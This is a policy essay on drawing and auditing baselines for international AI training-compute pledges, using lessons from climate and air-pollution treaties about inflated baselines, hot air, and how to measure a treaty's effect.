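The best-known government statements of late 2026 concern control over AI, and the published accounts of them mention no limit on training compute. At a September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

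Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the same trip, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his view that competition would not affect this agreement and that American labs needed to keep their lead.

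A compute baseline cannot assess these promises, because training compute is not evidence of whether they are being kept. Both countries could increase the compute used in their largest training runs fivefold a year and still have a person approve every major military operation. Either could also stop training large models and hand such decisions to the ones it already has. Continued growth in training compute therefore doesn't show that the promises are empty.

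The military promise may still be empty, because it requires no change if neither country intended to launch a major operation without human approval. To find out, an assessor would have to check military doctrine, weapons programmes and procurement plans from before the meeting. If, as Bessent indicated, the agreement leaves the competition for AI supremacy untouched, it should not earn either government credit for slower training.

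Britain's proposal is broader but has no compute figure either. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham calls for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, built on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
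- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

A country could meet all four guardrails at any scale of training. Checking whether it had met them would require incident records, inspection reports and evaluations of the models themselves. The second guardrail, openness about risks, could still help test compute pledges. If it included reporting the compute of large runs, the uncertainty bands would narrow.

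The proposal may become more specific, because Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. If the standards apply only above some level of training compute, an assessor could at least check whether any model in a given country is likely to reach that level.

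## Prevent inflated baselines and judge results afterwards

Climate policy shows why someone other than the government making a pledge should draft the baseline, though the government would usually like to do it itself. Many countries have stated their climate pledges as a cut from "business as usual", the emissions they would expect without new climate measures. The higher a government sets that figure, the larger its promised cut looks and the less it has to do.

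### Inflated climate baselines

*Projecting Emissions Baselines for National Climate Policy* (Clapp and Prag, 2012) counted eight countries with goals of this kind, including Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa. No standard international guidance existed on how to calculate the baseline.

Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, researchers at the University of Melbourne checked every pledge then made in this form. For Climate College's *Facts4COP21*, they compared each country's stated or implied baseline with a path based on its latest emissions data and on growth rates from the fifth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They found that Indonesia's baseline may have been too high by up to 889 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent and Turkey's by up to 752 million tonnes. Paraguay may have inflated its baseline by up to 300 percent.

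Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma (2024), in *A unified modelling framework for projecting sectoral greenhouse gas emissions*, later put 173 economies through a single model. It treats the emissions of each sector as a product:

emissions = emissions per unit of GDP × GDP per person × population

The model used the same "middle of the road" scenario family for every country's GDP and population, so governments could not substitute their own optimistic growth forecasts. The remaining term was estimated from past data. For 2030, the official baselines of Indonesia, Iran and Turkey were more than 50 percent above the model's median. All three countries might beat their unconditional pledges without any substantial change in policy or technology.

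Two quite different methods thus identified Indonesia and Turkey. The possible overstatements are also large. Turkey's is more than the country's total emissions in 2018, which were about 600 million tonnes.

Neither study shows that anyone inflated a baseline on purpose. Clapp and Prag mention that baselines for Mexico from several institutions differed by more than 60 percent for 2020, partly because the institutions counted different gases. Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma describe their uncertainty bands as a lower bound because the bands leave out uncertainty about GDP and population.

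Some baselines are inflated by mistake. Erickson and Broekhoff (2017), in *Baselines for assessing urban GHG abatement need to be transparent*, found that a study for C40, a network of large cities, had apparently failed to correct its GDP forecasts for inflation. At a little over 2 percent a year, that error alone doubled the baseline for 2050. They thought someone might have caught the error earlier if the study's forecasts of population, GDP and energy use had been published.

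A government can also raise the baseline after making the pledge. Mexico had promised to keep its 2030 emissions 22 percent below business as usual, and it repeated the promise in December 2020. But according to the *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker*, it had raised its business-as-usual forecast for 2030 by almost 2 percent in between. Climate Action Tracker calculated that the same 22 percent cut now allowed 774 million tonnes of emissions instead of 763 million. That increase depends on how much Mexico expects its forests and land to contribute, which the new document no longer stated. Under a different assumption about that contribution, the limit had not changed.

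Greenpeace challenged the update in court. Climate Change Laws of the World's *Greenpeace v. Instituto Nacional de Ecología y Cambio Climático and Others* records that an appeals court suspended the new pledge in September 2021. In December 2022 the same court ruled against Greenpeace, which had not proved that the new pledge was weaker than the old one. Proving that a baseline has moved is hard when the government decides which figures to publish.

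### Hot air

Climate negotiators use the term "hot air" for credit that a country receives for emissions reductions it never had to make. The problem dates to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set Russia's target relative to its 1990 emissions. Russian industry had collapsed after 1990, so Russia could meet the target without doing anything.

Hot air does the most harm when countries can sell it. Suppose two countries each promise to cap their stock of AI chips at 10 million H100-equivalents. The first would have had only 6 million anyway, and the second wants 14 million. Without trading, they end up with 16 million together. If the first can sell its unused 4 million to the second, they end up with 20 million, and both still keep their promises.

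Researchers have studied several limits on such sales. The most accurate would give a country credit only for reductions below an independent projection of its emissions, but governments would have to agree on the projection. A simpler limit uses past emissions, as when the Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol capped each country's allowance for 2013 to 2020 at its average emissions in 2008 to 2010. This kind of limit stops nearly all hot air, but it denies credit to a growing country that has made real cuts. A third would let every country sell only a small fixed percentage, which restricts honest sellers as much as the others.

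A limit based on past averages would work badly for training compute. If a country's largest run has grown 5× a year, the average over the last three years is only 41 percent of the latest year's run. The country would have to cut its largest run by more than half to earn any credit, even if freezing it would already be a great sacrifice. Of these remedies, only the independent projection makes sense for compute.

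Governments can also benefit from hot air without a market. China would benefit, for example, if the United States accepted a strict ceiling in exchange for a Chinese ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP that did not require China to reduce its training compute.

### How a government could inflate a compute baseline

The easiest way to inflate a baseline is to announce bigger plans. If a government persuaded the assessor that its developers' training compute was about to grow 6× a year instead of 5×, the baseline for the third year would rise by 73 percent. The assessor can guard against this by counting only chips on order, signed contracts and buildings under construction.

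A developer could also raise its baseline by actually speeding up before the reference date. Refrigerant makers have done this. The 2016 Kigali Amendment limits HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate, and set China's benchmark period at 2020 to 2022. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) describes producers hurrying to finish new plants before the benchmark period so they could compete for larger quotas later. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* argues that the resulting cap leaves room for China's emissions to grow. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund's *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) studies the same incentive in the years before that treaty.

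The Kigali negotiators gave producers more than three years' notice of the benchmark period, but a developer would need far less time to inflate a compute baseline. A company that uses a tenth of its research compute on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, could double the compute for one run by moving another tenth from other work.

The effect on the baseline depends on how the assessor fits the trend line. The table shows the effect if a developer doubled the compute of the last of the ten record-setting runs used earlier to fit a growth rate.

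| How the assessor draws the line | Inflation of the baseline after three years |
| --- | --- |
| Starts from the last run and refits the growth rate | 2.5-fold |
| Starts from the last run with a growth rate fixed beforehand | 2-fold |
| Starts from the refitted line | 1.6-fold |
| Uses data from before the inflated run | None |

The reference date should therefore already have passed when the parties first discuss it. A date before the talks began is best, since developers may act on rumours of a deal.

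Countries also like to choose their own start year. The 1991 Geneva Protocol on volatile organic compounds, a group of air pollutants, let them choose any benchmark year from 1984 to 1990. *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (Isaksen, 2018) lists their choices: 1984 for Switzerland and the United States, 1985 for Denmark, 1988 for Britain and France, and 1990 for Italy. A free choice lets each country pick the year that makes its later emissions look lowest, though some of these countries may have had good reasons for their choice, such as better data.

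For an American compute pledge today, starting from Grok 4 instead of GPT-6 Astra would make the baseline for the end of 2027 about four times as high. The government could defend that choice by saying, truthfully, that Grok 4's estimate is better documented. It could get a similar result by using one attribution rule for the baseline and another for the review.

Other tricks lower the measured result instead of raising the baseline, such as splitting a large run into pieces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s, which a developer could spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each by using methods for training across distant sites. An inspector who looked at one data centre at a time would never see a large run. A developer could also split a run in time, by training a model to just under the limit,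 saving it, and continuing under a new name. Three stages of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would each stay under a limit of 10²⁶, but the final model would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁶. The count therefore has to include the compute used at every stage and site.

Timing can also help a developer evade a pledge. GHG Protocol's *Mitigation Goal Standard*, a guide to accounting for climate goals, points out that under a single-year target, emissions can rise for most of the period and fall only just before the deadline. Similarly, a developer could finish a huge run in January, after a December review. Reviewers can catch this by asking how many operations have already been performed in unfinished runs.

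Finally, a government can withhold figures. It wants outsiders to overestimate its compute when they draw the baseline and to underestimate it when they review the pledge. Reviewers could respond by using whichever end of the uncertainty range is less favorable to that government. Suppose outsiders estimate an undisclosed run at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with an error of a factor of 3 either way. Reviewers would count the run as 10²⁶ FLOP if it is the starting point for the baseline, and as 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it took place during the pledge. The government could avoid both adjustments by letting inspectors confirm the real number.

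This rule is only for credit and compliance. For the best estimate of what happened, the assessor should still use the middle value.

### Fix the rules before signing

Most of these tricks depend on choices that someone makes after learning which answer would be convenient. The parties can prevent that by settling the method early:

1. Before negotiating the size of the cut, they appoint an estimator that neither government controls.
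2. The estimator takes a snapshot of the data from before the talks began. It fixes the frontier cut-off, attribution rule, starting level, growth rate and supply ceiling, and lists the policies in force.
3. It publishes the data, the code and the uncertainty band. If developers supply confidential figures, outside reviewers check them and the estimator publishes ranges.
4. The parties agree which events will trigger a revision, and what the estimator will change if one occurs.
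5. They also agree how they will judge the pledge's effect at the end, including the date from which they will measure it.
6. At each review, the estimator runs the same code on the new data and publishes the original and revised baselines side by side.

Two teams estimating the baseline would be better than one, provided that they don't see each other's results until both have finished. If their baselines differ by a factor of 3, the pledge has to be strict enough to count as restraint under both.

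Clapp and Prag recommend a technical review by third parties and raise the idea of accrediting the reviewers. Revising a baseline on a fixed schedule may be too slow if a recession begins just after an update, so they suggest a trigger for revision, such as GDP growth that differs from the forecast by more than a set percentage. Because official data often arrive late, Clapp and Prag also advise publishing several scenarios at the start, so that a country could switch to another one without redoing the whole model.

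Growth in the world's chip stock of less than 2× or more than 4× a year might trigger a revision to a compute baseline that assumed 3×. A new export control, the end of an old one, or the discovery of a large error in the historical data could also trigger one. A change of government should not, although Clapp and Prag note that in practice it can.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives its technical body more freedom, letting it adjust the compute thresholds as it sees fit based on what it learns about AI trends from the runs it monitors. That discretion is reasonable for a safety limit, which has to become stricter if better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous. But a baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the pledge, and discretion to adjust it would give both governments a reason to lobby the estimator.

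### Frozen and updated baselines

After a country signs a pledge, the estimator can leave the baseline unchanged or recalculate it when conditions change. With a frozen baseline, developers know years ahead how much compute they may use. But as the GHG Protocol's guide explains, a frozen baseline mixes the effects of a country's own efforts with those of outside changes such as economic growth. It may also tempt a government to choose unrealistic assumptions at the start. An updated baseline makes it easier to separate effort from luck, but it takes more work and leaves the limit uncertain.

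Suppose a country's largest run at signing used 10²⁶ FLOP, and its government promises that its largest run after three years will be 60 percent below the baseline. The estimator expected growth of 5× a year. The next table shows what the promise requires if growth without the pledge would have been slower or faster than that.

| True growth without the pledge | Level without the pledge (FLOP) | Limit from frozen baseline (FLOP) | Cut it requires | Limit from updated baseline (FLOP) | Cut it requires |
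| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | None | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 60% |
| 5× | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 60% | 5 × 10²⁷ | 60% |
| 6× | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 77% | 8.6 × 10²⁷ | 60% |

The updated limit always requires the same effort, which seems fair to the country. But it lets the largest training run grow most during a boom, when other countries are likely to worry most about AI. The frozen limit is stricter during a boom, but it has no effect during a slump.

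The best solution is for the pledge to name a fixed number, here 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, that later forecasts cannot change. The estimator then updates the baseline only to judge how much restraint keeping the pledge required. Mexico's pledge instead fixed the percentage, so the permitted emissions rose with the forecast.

A pledge can change the conditions that the estimator uses to update the baseline. Roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so if an American pledge led companies to order fewer chips, the world's stock would grow more slowly. An estimator who treated this as an ordinary shortage would lower the baseline and erase part of the pledge's effect. The estimator can safely update a small country's baseline when the world's chip supply changes, but for the United States would first have to find out whether supply fell because factories could not make the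 chips or because American companies ordered fewer.

### Why a country fell below its baseline

If nobody has cheated and a country's largest training run is far below the bottom of the uncertainty band after three years, something probably held it back, but not necessarily the pledge. The country's developers may have found a way to train good models with smaller runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or run out of money. A large run may also have been missed.

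The hardest case is a government that made the pledge because it already expected a slowdown. Its officials might know that the leading developer had cancelled a cluster, and see a chance to get credit for the slowdown. The country's training compute would then fall below a baseline drawn from public data, and the timing would make the pledge look like the cause. Downs and colleagues had the same worry about arms treaties. To rule out this possibility, reviewers need budgets, chip orders and construction plans from before the talks, including those the government would rather not show.

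Comparing signatories with countries that did not sign can help to separate these causes. If the two groups followed similar trends before a treaty and diverged afterwards, the treaty is a plausible cause. Researchers have had some of their best opportunities to make this comparison with European agreements on air pollution.

### What the sulphur protocols achieved

In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, governments promised to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. Emissions fell considerably in the countries that ratified it. But in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) studied 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994 and concluded that the protocol had no discernible effect on emissions once they allowed for the fact that countries chose whether to join.

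Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Using data from 30 European countries for 1960 to 2002, they compared the change in emissions among ratifiers with the change among other countries over the same years (a difference-in-differences design). The Helsinki Protocol seemed to have reduced emissions by about 3 percent a year, or more than a fifth over eight years.

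Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) then published a version that covered the same number of countries and the same years but let each country's emissions follow their own curved trend. The effect was no longer significant.

Isaksen thinks the curved trends hid the treaty's effect. If a treaty gradually reduces a country's emissions, a flexible curve fitted to the whole period will follow that reduction, so the baseline will include it as if it would have happened anyway. An assessor who refits a compute trend with data from after the pledge can make the same mistake.

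Isaksen's own study used a method called synthetic control. For each country that ratified, it builds an artificial twin from a weighted average of countries that did not. The weights are chosen by computer so that the twin matches the real country's emissions, and factors that influence them, before the treaty. The effect in year t is then:

effect(t) = Y(t) − [w₁ × Y₁(t) + w₂ × Y₂(t) + …]

Y(t) is the real country's emissions, Y₁(t) and Y₂(t) are those of the comparison countries, and the weights w add up to 1. To see whether a gap could be due to chance, Isaksen repeated the calculation for countries that had not ratified, as if they had. A real effect should be larger than most of these false effects.

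The study used worldwide emissions data from 1970 to 2008, so it could include comparison countries outside Europe. It excluded Germany and other countries heavily affected by the Soviet collapse. Measured from 1980, average emissions in the countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol were 23 percent below those of their twins after five years and 22 percent below after ten. For later protocols on nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, the reductions after ten years were 18 and 20 percent, respectively.

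But when Isaksen measured Helsinki's effect from 1987, the year the protocol entered into force, the effect was small and no longer significant. Almost all the separation had happened before then. Isaksen attributes this to governments cutting early, because they had signed a general convention on air pollution in 1979 and expected a protocol to follow. Isaksen also acknowledges that countries whose emissions were already falling may have been more willing to ratify.

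Starting in 1980 makes sense for judging the whole effort that began with the convention, but it is less convincing as evidence for the Helsinki Protocol alone, which nobody signed until 1985. The twins matched the earlier trends, but that match doesn't explain why the paths separated after 1980. Careful researchers studying the same protocol found either no effect or a large one, depending on the trend and start date they used. That is a strong reason to settle both before anyone sees the results of an AI pledge.

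### Two dominant countries

Isaksen notes that testing the effect on a single country at the usual 5 percent level requires at least 41 comparison countries. Two countries dominate frontier AI, so far fewer than 41 are available for comparison.

A synthetic control for the United States would also be a poor match. It is an average of other countries, so it cannot grow faster than the fastest-growing of them. If American compute grows faster than compute anywhere else, no such average can reproduce its path.

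The remaining option is to compare the two countries with each other, but each reacts to what the other does. Suppose an American pledge holds the growth of training compute over two years to 10-fold instead of 25-fold, a true cut of 60 percent. China made no pledge, and its compute would have grown 8.4-fold. An analyst who uses China as the comparison assumes that, without the pledge, American growth would have kept its usual ratio to Chinese growth.

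| How China reacts | China's growth over two years | Apparent American cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It carries on as before | 8.4-fold | 60% |
| It slows down, because it has less to keep up with | 6-fold | 44% |
| It speeds up to take the lead | 12-fold | 72% |

The pledge looks most effective when China races ahead, the outcome its supporters would least want. Similarly, in climate policy, a factory that moves abroad lowers emissions in one country and raises them in the comparison country.

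Capabilities are no easier to compare. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's discoveries. If the leader pauses, the follower has less and less to pick up as it gets closer, so its progress slows too. Comparing the two would therefore understate the pause's effect.

If both countries make pledges at the same time, neither can serve as a comparison for the other, so reviewers have to look for the effect inside each country. A limit that holds developers back should affect the size of their training runs. If several developers had planned larger runs before the talks but stop at 80 or 90 percent of the limit, the limit is a likely reason. If the largest run is at a tenth of the limit, something else is probably holding developers back.

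Reviewers can also check whether the government acted, since refusing a licence, amending a law or making a company cancel an order leaves dated records. Comparing a country's largest developers with smaller ones that the ceiling does not affect could also help. But the smaller developers may get the chips that the large ones can no longer use, and their growth would then exaggerate the ceiling's effect.

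This evidence is also available sooner. The compute baseline is most informative in the second and third years, but an agreement may not last that long. In one of Gan's worked examples, an agreement to pause frontier AI remains in both countries' interests for only 18.9 months, because growing compute makes a secret breakout faster. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they suggest that reviewers may have to decide whether a pledge is working before they can judge it from the compute trend.

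If a pledge expires without renewal, reviewers can also check whether developers start larger runs soon afterwards. Developers that had been waiting for the limit to end should do so, especially if they kept buying chips. If developers keep their runs the same size despite having the chips and money for larger ones, the pledge was probably not what was limiting them.
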